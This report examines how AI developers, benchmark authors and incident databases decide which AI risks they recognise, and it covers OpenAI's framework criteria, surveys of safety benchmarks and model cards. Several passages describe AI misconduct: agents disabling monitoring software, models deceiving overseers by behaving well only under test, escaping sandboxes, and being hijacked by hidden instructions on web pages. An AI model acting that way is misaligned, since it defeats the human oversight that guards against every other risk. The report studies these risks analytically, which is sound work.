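In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework without making it a research category. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they fail, but the quoted sentence refers to the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI may have meant severity.

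Measurability is a less likely explanation. The beta version already defined its levels by comparing a model's persuasiveness with that of human work, such as an article in a reputable newspaper, and researchers can test this experimentally. The harm from persuasion is much harder to express in deaths or dollars, since a manipulated election might be a disaster without directly injuring anyone.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to the Critical level in the beta. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

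OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. As Fortune noted, the company looks for violations by monitoring how people use models after release. OpenAI still recognizes persuasion as a risk, but has removed it from the tests and thresholds that can delay a release under this framework.

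### The search for unknown risks

The beta version included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that the company had not yet identified. OpenAI wrote that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to keep looking for new categories, keep up with research, and watch for misuse that might reveal a threat it had overlooked.

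The main text of Version 2 describes no comparable workstream for finding missing categories. OpenAI still promises to review its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and it consults outside experts. The research categories add work on five poorly understood risks, but all five already have names. The fault-tree experiments found that people give too little weight to causes missing from a list, and a team assigned to look for missing categories would at least remind them that the list may be incomplete.

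The 2023 promise may have had little practical effect. OpenAI did not specify how the workstream would find unknown risks, and a company can look for them without publicly committing to it. The two versions show that OpenAI's commitment changed, but they are little evidence of how many new risks its staff found.

### Four risks under the five criteria

The table shows how each criterion affects the list when applied to four quite different risks. OpenAI itself put biological weapons in a tracked category and the undermining of safeguards in a research category. The other entries are inferences from the wording of the criteria, and some are debatable.

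| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | An agent undermining safeguards | Slow loss of human influence | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Not well enough | No | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Through other risks | Unclear | Only in total |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Possibly | Only at a late stage | No |
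| Result | Tracked | Research category; measurability is the main obstacle | Excluded by measurability | Excluded by the last criterion, and perhaps by severity |

The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon easily meets OpenAI's rule. Staff can test the model's knowledge of each step, an attack could kill thousands of people, and the deaths would be irreversible.

An *agent* is an AI system that acts on its own to carry out tasks, such as by running programs. If an agent disables the software that monitors it, nobody dies as a direct result, but the company may lose its protection against every other risk. OpenAI does not say which criterion keeps this capability off the tracked list. The most likely one is measurability, because the category covers a model's inclination to undermine safeguards as well as its ability, and a model inclined to deceive its overseers might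 behave well during a test. The danger is real, since one of OpenAI's own models escaped from a test in July 2026.

OpenAI acknowledges this danger in the framework's cybersecurity section. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes, the closed environments in which staff run tests, and so compromise the company's ability to deal with all other risks. But OpenAI judged that the danger was not ready for its own threshold.

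Slow loss of human influence means people gradually hand decisions in business and government to AI systems until they can no longer steer their own society. No test of one model's abilities would closely track this, because the outcome depends on what many institutions do over many years. The loss also might not count as severe, because OpenAI defines severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a society could lose control of its future while remaining healthy and rich. The loss might become irremediable, but perhaps only when it was too late to act on a test result.

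Emotional dependence on chatbots harms people one at a time. Researchers can survey users and study their conversations, so the harm is at least partly measurable. The total could be large enough to count as severe. If a service had 500 million users and 1 in 100,000 was gravely harmed, 5,000 people would be affected, although OpenAI does not say whether it adds up separate cases like this. But the harm develops over time, and the company can change the model when it notices a problem. So dependence is neither instantaneous nor irremediable as a risk to the population, even if an individual death is both.

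### Severity and measurability together

If recognizing a risk means putting it on the tracked list, the rule supports the claim that recognized risks are more measurable. OpenAI explicitly requires tracked risks to be measurable, so readers don't have to infer that preference from the list itself.

The rule also counts against the claim that recognized risks are less severe, because severity is another condition for tracking a risk. OpenAI has a tracked category for a biological attack that has never happened, but none for chatbot dependence, an obvious present-day concern.

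The rule also does not simply favour near-term risks. Casper and colleagues argue that people neglect harms without a precedent, but OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes outcomes that people could already cause without advanced AI. The list includes self-improvement, although its worst effects were still in the future when OpenAI wrote Version 2. The condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes gradual harms, whether they have already begun or would start decades from now.

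An imaginary set of 20 hazards shows how selecting for both severity and measurability would affect which hazards are left untracked. Ten are severe, with an expected harm of 100 each, and ten are mild, with an expected harm of 1 each. Half of each group is measurable, and all 20 are equally likely and meet the other three criteria. OpenAI's rule would track only the five hazards that are both severe and measurable.

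If the company solves all five tracked hazards, total expected harm falls from 1,010 to 510, and the average per hazard falls from 50.5 to 34. But about half the total harm remains, and leaders who looked only at the tracked list would not see it. Nearly all of it comes from five severe hazards that no one can measure.

The result changes if the unmeasurable severe hazards are much worse than the measurable ones. Let each of them have an expected harm of $x$. The residue is more severe on average than the original mix if

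$$\frac{5x + 10}{15} > \frac{510 + 5x}{20},$$

which means that $x$ must be greater than 298. In this example, severe hazards that resist measurement would have to be about three times as bad as those that do not. OpenAI's framework gives no way to tell whether that is so. It does show that a rule can leave out very large risks even though the average risk it leaves out is mild.

### What other companies commit to

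Like OpenAI, other companies work from a short list of risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it fully met the highest standard. One of two researchers scored each criterion first, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

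The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. OpenAI had the highest score for risk identification, at 32%, against a median of 16%. Cohere, Naver and Microsoft had the lowest, at 7%. Within this category, OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43% for classifying known risks, but all 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% for processes that would identify unknown risks.

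Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, indicate that *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no company that explicitly said it aimed to discover risk categories nobody had identified before.

A company with a low score may still look for unknown risks. The researchers gave credit only for practices written in the companies' frameworks. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but a paper does not commit the company to continuing the practice. The scores also depend on judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

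Failing to look for unknown risks makes a list incomplete but not necessarily biased. Companies' reasons for leaving out *known* risks are better evidence of bias, but most companies give few. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain how the excluded categories fail to meet them. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria, so the two companies' similar criteria are not independent evidence.

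Cohere is more explicit. It excludes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as AI autonomy and self-replication, because it considers the methods of existing studies immature and often finds no clear scenario or well-developed tests. So a second company leaves out potentially catastrophic risks partly because researchers cannot yet study them well.

Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four risk areas, typically chosen from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These risks are serious, so any bias in the industry's lists is more specific than a preference for small dangers.

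### Risks that regulators put on the list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The document addresses all four risks, including the manipulation risks that OpenAI had dropped from its other framework a year earlier.

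The new document also sets a much lower bar for harm. It covers, among other things, a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI sets out three tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorized action. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. The tiers cover the undermining of safeguards more definitely than the Preparedness Framework does, although OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

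Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Regulators obliged the company to address manipulation by adding it to their list, but they did not give its staff a test that could delay a release. Emotional dependence and the slow loss of human influence still have no clear place in OpenAI's categories, because the company defines loss of control as an inability to direct or shut down a model, and manipulation as a strategic distortion of behaviour.

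When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The five criteria therefore still applied alongside the regulators' list.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The reasons were the July break-in and the possibility that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said outside organizations would help with the revision.

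Accounts differ on whether the team responsible for this work still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the team's disbanding in July, but OpenAI says it still exists.

OpenAI continued to use the April 2025 version of its framework. It linked to that version in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, where it judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, none of which is a new framework. They include a revision of the Model Spec, one of the places to which OpenAI had moved its handling of persuasion. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI organized the revised text around five values, including human agency, and asked models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current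 models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

OpenAI seems not to have replaced Version 2 by November 2026, so the latest published version still included the measurability criterion. Two later posts suggest how OpenAI's approach might change. One of them, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage of a model's life, starting with sandboxes during research and continuing with monitoring during use. Some of these safeguards could contain a harm that nobody had listed, although monitoring still requires some idea of what to look for.

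OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that AI developers share standards based on capability thresholds. OpenAI would prefer to base the thresholds on *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Before going beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to meet criteria centred on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

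This is a proposal for the industry and does not replace the five criteria. One advantage of a general capability threshold over the present rule is that it could require caution before anyone had identified a particular harm or built a test for it. It would still rely on measurement, and a model's skill at predicting text might be a poor guide to harms such as emotional dependence, which depend heavily on how people use the model.

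## What 210 safety benchmarks test for

OpenAI and Cohere leave some severe risks off their lists partly because nobody has a good test for them. Many published tests are *safety benchmarks*, fixed sets of test items with a score for comparing how safely AI models behave. If researchers mostly write benchmarks for familiar and convenient problems, companies' lists will tend to favor those problems too. In this section, a recognized risk is one that researchers have written a test for, whether or not anyone runs that test before a release.

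### How the review sorted the benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched a preprint library and the major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts to confirm that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. They count any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety, so the sample ranges from tests for offensive language to tests for self-driving cars.

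They coded the benchmarks in batches. They found no substantially new patterns after the first 160, but continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark, a second checked the result, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They describe their exact counts as indications of a trend, not precise measurements.

Yu and colleagues used a grid called the Rumsfeld matrix to sort the benchmarks by the kind of risk they test for. The grid classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them, that is, have evidence of how they happen.

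| Kind of risk | Aware? | Understood? | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | ToxiGen uses established prompts to measure toxic text | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | JADE searches for new attacks that cause failures of an expected kind | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | CARNOVEL tests self-driving systems in scenes unlike their training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | LLMArena puts several models together and reveals unexpected behaviour, such as herding | 2 |

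The "unknown knowns" are problems that specialists in another field understand but AI safety testers overlook. For instance, engineers have long known that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data, but few safety benchmarks test for this.

Benchmarks for known knowns make up 81% of the sample. Together with those for known unknowns, they account for 203 of the 210 benchmarks, so almost all of them test for risks people already knew about. The benchmarks for known unknowns mostly look for new ways to trigger a familiar failure. GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, for example, search for new jailbreaks.

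### Why two of the cells are nearly empty

Finding only two benchmarks for unknown unknowns is weak evidence that researchers neglect such risks. The number is low partly because designing a benchmark normally requires deciding in advance what counts as a failure, which is impossible for a danger nobody has thought of. And once somebody publishes a test for a danger, the danger is no longer unknown.

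Exploratory methods can partly get around this. The other benchmark in this cell comes from Ethan Perez and colleagues, who in 2023 published a large set of test questions written by language models. The questions revealed tendencies that nobody had anticipated, including *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o two years later, its release checks still included no test for sycophancy. So a risk can be documented in research and still go unrecognized, in practice, by the people who decide on a release.

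The sample may also over-represent certain subjects. The search terms included "fairness", "bias" and "privacy" but nothing specific to weapons, hacking or loss of control, so a benchmark for those risks entered the sample only if its title or abstract also used a general term such as "safety". Stopping when no new patterns appear is a sensible way to collect the range of practices in a field, but it doesn't guarantee that they appear in their true proportions.

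The main imbalance would remain even if many of the classifications were wrong. If 30 of the 170 known knowns belonged in other cells, the remaining 140 would still make up two-thirds of the sample. The sample is a much less reliable guide to how much research goes into prejudice and how much into weapons.

### Counting questions against the EU's list

The European Union's Code of Practice lists capabilities and tendencies that can contribute to its four named risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) took 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the Code and counted how many individual benchmark questions, rather than whole benchmarks, tested for each.

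The researchers looked at which benchmarks five large developers used in their public reports. They selected five of those benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers used those labels to choose the best of three AI models as a classifier. That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the full set. A question could count under several headings.

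| Fault or capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
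| Automated AI research | 0 |

The last four rows all concern loss of control. Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions relevant to that risk, or 0.4% of the total, and 813 of them were about misalignment with human values. Most of those 813 were exam questions about ethical theories, which test what a model knows about ethics rather than how it behaves.

The large numbers at the top of the table are almost as misleading. About 83% of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, because the classifier treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit falsehoods, supplied only 738. The total of 100,000 hallucination questions therefore mostly reflects the size of a general-knowledge exam rather than developers' concern about hallucination. Similarly, 96% of the bias questions come from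 a single benchmark, BBQ.

The zeros are probably right for these six benchmarks, but the validation does little to confirm them. Although the classifier agreed well with the experts overall, a sample of 597 questions would contain hardly any on subjects this rare, so it cannot show whether the classifier would recognize a question about evading oversight.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. According to the researchers' own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but these were not among the six benchmarks counted. The count of 17 questions about weapons of mass destruction therefore comes from mostly general-purpose exams and greatly understates what the companies tested.

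### Near-term risks and newer benchmarks

Prandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to history. People could observe prejudice and misinformation in language models long before highly autonomous models existed, so tests for those faults came first. This supports the claim that recognized risks are nearer in time, at least for the six benchmarks that developers cited most often. Most of these dated from 2022 or earlier, when few people had an AI agent they could test for attempts to evade oversight.

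Researchers have since written many safety benchmarks for agents. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found two from 2023 and a total of 40 by early 2026. They compare the benchmarks using ten categories of risk, including autonomy and control, which includes resisting shutdown and deceiving overseers. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (September 2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the EU's four risks, including loss of control. Some coverage now exists, though they say it is still uneven.

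The bias towards near-term risks therefore looks at least partly like a delay in testing for longer-term ones. That fits the view of some of Dai's readers that problems become apparent as systems grow more capable. The delay can still do harm if companies release a dangerous system before benchmarks cover its risks.

Li and colleagues also found that the newer benchmarks disproportionately test for risks that come from outside the agent, such as a web page with hidden instructions that hijack an agent when it reads them. Fewer benchmarks test for risks that arise from the agent's own goals. Both kinds of risk exist now, so a preference for near-term risks cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a tester can easily write a malicious web page but would struggle to create a situation that exposes a model's inclination to deceive its overseers.

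### Convenient ways to measure a risk

A collection of benchmarks can show which forms of a risk researchers choose to measure, but it cannot show directly that they neglect unmeasurable risks, because every benchmark measures something. Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks (89%) use a fixed dataset, and that 143 (68%) test a model with a single question and answer. They argue that most benchmark authors choose prompts that make measurement easy.

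A test that examines a single exchange can catch an insult or a dangerous recipe, but not manipulation that builds up over weeks of conversation or a harmless-looking plan that goes wrong at its tenth step. Casper and colleagues made a similar point about prejudice, saying that developers measure the explicit kind and miss the subtle kind. In both cases the risk is recognized, but people who rely on the test see only the part that is easiest to measure.

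Benchmarks can understate even the risks they measure. Emmerson and colleagues gave 18 models reworded versions of published test items and placed the same requests in simulated workplaces. When they counted only each model's worst response to each item instead of averaging the results, scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some drop was inevitable, since a minimum is never higher than an average, but its size shows how much a model's behaviour can vary with the wording and setting of a request.

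Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out. The fault-tree experiments suggest that readers of the others will not allow enough for the omissions. Emmerson and colleagues found something similar when they asked 21 volunteers to explore their website of safety scores. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. This was a small convenience sample, and the volunteers were rating their own understanding.

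### Benchmarks and release decisions

The number of benchmarks for a risk is a poor guide to how much that risk affects a release decision. A hundred published benchmarks for prejudice may never delay a release, but one private test for help with biological weapons can if the company has tied a threshold to it, as OpenAI has for its tracked categories.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use specialized, often confidential evaluations by outside organizations such as METR and Apollo, a group that tests models for deception. They argue that this secrecy supports their point, because regulators and the public cannot rely on evidence they never see. That is a fair criticism of public accountability, but it does not show that the companies are unaware of the risks, and perceived risk depends on the companies' awareness.

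The most serious tests may also be missing from the public record for good reason. Detailed questions about making a weapon could help someone make one, so their writers may choose not to publish them. Public benchmarks would then seem to neglect severe risks even if companies tested for them thoroughly.

Gaps in the tests would matter less if a model's good behaviour on tested risks reliably predicted good behaviour on others. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks covering three kinds of risk and compared how the models ranked on each. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no more than chance would produce. The check is limited because it used only four benchmarks, but it gives decision-makers no reason to assume that a model that does well on existing tests would also do well on risks those tests don't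 cover.

### What the scores say about severity

Some of the gravest risks are among the best understood. Yu and colleagues classified WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, as a known known, the best-understood category, along with two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. OR-Bench tests for an everyday nuisance, models refusing harmless requests, but they classified it as a known unknown, which is a less understood category.

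The scores rarely reflect how severe a model's failures are. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. A model that produces insults on five of 100 test items would get the same 95% score as one that gives useful advice on nerve agents five times. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgment or an AI model's ratings, or give no reason.

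Yu and colleagues estimated how much copyright violations might cost a platform that receives 3.65 million queries a year, to show what it would take to turn a benchmark score into expected harm. About 1% of real queries follow a known jailbreak pattern, which would mean 36,500 jailbreak attempts a year. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 0.6% of jailbreak tests involving copyright, so 219 of those attempts would produce violations. If 0.2% of the violations led to a lawsuit or payment, the platform would face one roughly every two years. At a typical US award of $31,591, it would pay about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. They had no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so the calculation assumes that all of them do.

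They deliberately used a typical award instead of an extreme one, and put the high end of the range at $2.9 million. But expected harm is an average, which a few enormous awards can raise greatly. If the logarithms of the awards followed a bell curve with the spread they report, the average award would be about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost would rise by the same factor. So even this attempt to account for severity leaves out much of the harm from the worst cases.

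These surveys give fair support to the claims that the risks researchers publicly test for are easier to measure and nearer in time than the ones they neglect. The surveys cannot show whether the tested risks are also less severe. That would require severity ratings for both tested and untested risks, and most benchmark authors have not rated the severity of even their own test items.

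## Risks in model cards, compared with reported harms

A developer can warn about a risk without having a test for it, so written warnings could cover hazards that benchmarks miss. Many developers publish such warnings in a *model card*, a document that accompanies an AI model and describes its uses, limits and risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks in these cards with the risks researchers write about and with harms that have already happened. In this comparison, developers recognize a risk if they mention it in a model card, and researchers do if they include it in a published framework of AI risks.

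### How the study collected and sorted the risks

The cards come from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model. In July 2024 it had 461,181 model cards. Rao and colleagues searched them for sections on subjects such as limitations, bias, misuse and safety, and found at least one such section in 64,116 cards (14%).

Most of these sections were blank or copied. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the website's standard text asking for a description of the risks. Others just referred readers to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risks. Many of those repeated another card word for word, and removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards with unique text.

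The researchers used GPT-4o to find each risk in these cards and rewrite it as a short phrase starting with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". On a sample of 50 cards, GPT-4o's results matched those of human annotators 90% of the time. The researchers then merged near-duplicates, partly by hand, which left 2,863 different risks.

The study used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, to represent the researchers' view. For actual harms, it used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, mostly from the news. The database contained 869 incidents in January 2025.

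GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. It classified each item three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators for 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks. They also matched 83% of the existing human labels for the repository's own risks. Some mismatches were reasonable because a risk can fit more than one category, such as AI-generated text that spreads both falsehoods and prejudice.

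### Different gaps in the two lists

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| Technical failures and AI system safety | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
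| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Bias and technical failures make up 82% of the risks developers mention but 51% of incidents. Developers can often see these faults before release, for example when a speech recognizer makes more errors with one dialect than another. This supports the claim that recognized risks are easier to measure than others. Developers hardly ever mention broader effects on society, such as growing inequality.

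Researchers' focus also differs from the incident record, but in a different way. They write about socioeconomic and environmental harm five times as often as it appears among the incidents, and about bias much less often than it appears there.

The developers' and researchers' lists differ more from each other than either does from the recorded incidents. To match the incidents, 30% of the developers' mentions would have to move to a different category, compared with 23% of the researchers' risks. For one list to match the other, 45% of it would have to move. An equal mix of the two lists would be closer to the incidents than either list alone, with 18% having to move.

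Combining the developers' and researchers' lists would still leave fraud underrepresented, because both groups neglect it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 14.7% of incidents, but only 2.4% of developers' mentions and 4.6% of researchers' risks. In one incident, criminals used *deepfakes*, realistic fake videos or recordings of people, to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest model-card warning Rao and colleagues cite is that a video model "outputs realistic faces", from which a reader would learn almost nothing about fraud. Rao and colleagues think both groups miss such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

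Malicious use as a whole makes up 17% of the researchers' risks and 22% of the incidents, though this smaller gap is less certain. People labelled the researchers' risks but GPT-4o labelled the incidents, so part of the gap may come from the labelling. When GPT-4o classified the repository's risks as a check, it labelled as malicious use 32 risks that people had put in other categories, about 3% of the repository. The gap for fraud is probably too large to explain this way. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) also found a lot of malicious use, identifying it in 198 of the 499 incidents it classified by hand.

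The neglect of fraud counts against the claim that unrecognized risks are further in the future, because criminals already use AI for scams. It fits better with the claim that unrecognized risks are harder to measure, since a developer cannot easily test before release how criminals will use a model.

### Whose recognition the cards record

Model cards on Hugging Face are weak evidence of what leaders at OpenAI or Google know when they decide whether to release a model. Most people who publish models there do not work for the companies that build the most advanced systems, and many adapt an existing model and reuse its card. OpenAI tests whether its models can help with hacking and biological weapons, but cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together make up only 0.3% of the risks in the cards.

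Copying also affects the percentages. Rao and colleagues calculated the developers' shares from all 37,401 mentions of a risk, about 13 for each distinct risk, including those in duplicate cards. They counted repeats because the other two sources can also contain the same risk or harm more than once. The shares describe what readers of model cards encounter, but they exaggerate how many developers thought of a risk independently.

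Some developers may know about a danger but leave it out of the model card because they dislike writing documentation or, as Casper and colleagues noted about companies, fear that a written warning could be used against them in court. Between October 2022 and July 2024, the share of cards with a section on risks fell from 17% to 14%. But among the distinct risks that developers did describe, the share about malicious use rose fourfold, to 4%, so the risks described may slowly be becoming more like the incidents reported.

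### Six filters between a harm and a database

Comparing lists of risks with recorded incidents is only fair if the record represents actual harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the AI Incident Database and concluded that it is neither complete nor representative. The database depends on news reports, almost all of them in English, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. Contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that reach the news.

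A few contributors can affect the number of reported incidents. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect this number partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database:

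1. *Detection*: the harm happens and people are able to notice it.
2. *Attribution*: someone realizes that AI was involved.
3. *Recording*: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. *Disclosure*: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. *Capture*: the database picks up the report.
6. *Scope*: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

These filters can greatly distort a count of harms. Suppose delivery robots injure 1,000 pedestrians in one year, while a credit-scoring system unfairly refuses loans to 50,000 people in certain postcodes. The injuries are sudden and obvious, but someone refused a loan may never find out that a computer made the decision or that their neighbours were refused too.

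| Filter | Injuries that pass | Injuries left | Loan refusals that pass | Loan refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | | 50,000 |
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 30% | 15,000 |
| Attribution | 80% | 720 | 20% | 3,000 |
| Recording | 90% | 648 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | 60% | 389 | 20% | 300 |
| Capture | 50% | 194 | 30% | 90 |
| Scope | 100% | 194 | 50% | 45 |

In a hypothetical example, injuries make up 2% of the harms but 81% of the records in the database. No single filter favours injuries by more than four to one, but the rates multiply across filters, so an injury is 216 times as likely as a loan refusal to be recorded. Nobody has measured the real percentages.

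The scope of incident databases excludes some harms by definition. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, both define an incident as a single event. A gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots is not a single event, so it is unlikely to appear in either.

### How a better record would change the comparison

These filters could explain the whole difference between researchers' emphasis on socioeconomic and environmental harm and its share of recorded incidents. Only 31 of the 869 incidents in the database are of this kind. If there were six times as many, and the same number of every other kind, they would make up 18% of the total, the same share that researchers give them. An undercount of that size is quite plausible for slow harms. Rao and colleagues consider the researchers' emphasis forward-looking,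 because systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

The same correction would make the developers' list look worse, since only 0.5% of their mentions concern these harms. Their emphasis on bias might look more reasonable, though, because Mengesha and colleagues expect many cases of discrimination to go unrecorded, especially if the victims cannot afford to sue. The true share may therefore be well above 27%.

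Fraud might be over-represented in the database, since Li, Bickersteth and colleagues suspect that sensational and easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonations, get too much coverage. But even if half the fraud incidents were removed, fraud would still account for 8% of the remainder, well above its share in either list. The evidence that fraud is neglected is therefore stronger than the evidence that the researchers overemphasize harm to society.

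### Slow harms to children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Two people coded each incident and agreed reasonably well on the type of harm.

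The most common specific harm to an individual child was sexualization, mainly through AI-generated images, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualization is the larger problem. A fake nude image circulating at a school is a clear event that parents, police and reporters can respond to, but a child may become dependent on a chatbot in private, over months, without any event that someone would report. They conclude that slow harms are probably undercounted, but they infer this from how reporting works and did not measure the missing cases.

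Sometimes a slow harm gets recorded because it ends in a sudden one. In a widely reported case from 2024, a fourteen-year-old boy talked to a chatbot character for months before killing himself. Jiao and colleagues classified the harm as loss of life. If he had become withdrawn and stopped seeing his friends but had not died, the incident would probably not be in any database.

Benchmarks that test a single reply would miss this kind of harm too. The researchers traced the main failure to how people designed, deployed or governed the product around the model in 779 of the 1,331 incidents, and to the model's own technical behaviour in only 196. They treat these figures as provisional because the coders agreed less about causes than about harms.

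Mengesha and colleagues used data from outside the AI Incident Database to estimate how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. They estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. In the database, they found reports on two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025.

The estimate starts with the estimated number of Americans who used chatbots each week. OpenAI had reported that in a given week about 0.15% of its users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate applies that share to all chatbots, then multiplies by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's own tests. The result depends heavily on the assumption that users and replies were similar across companies. A poor reply is also far less serious than a suicide, so the result does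 not imply that millions of deaths went unrecorded. But the millions of conversations are still instances of a known failure, and almost none of them appear in the record.

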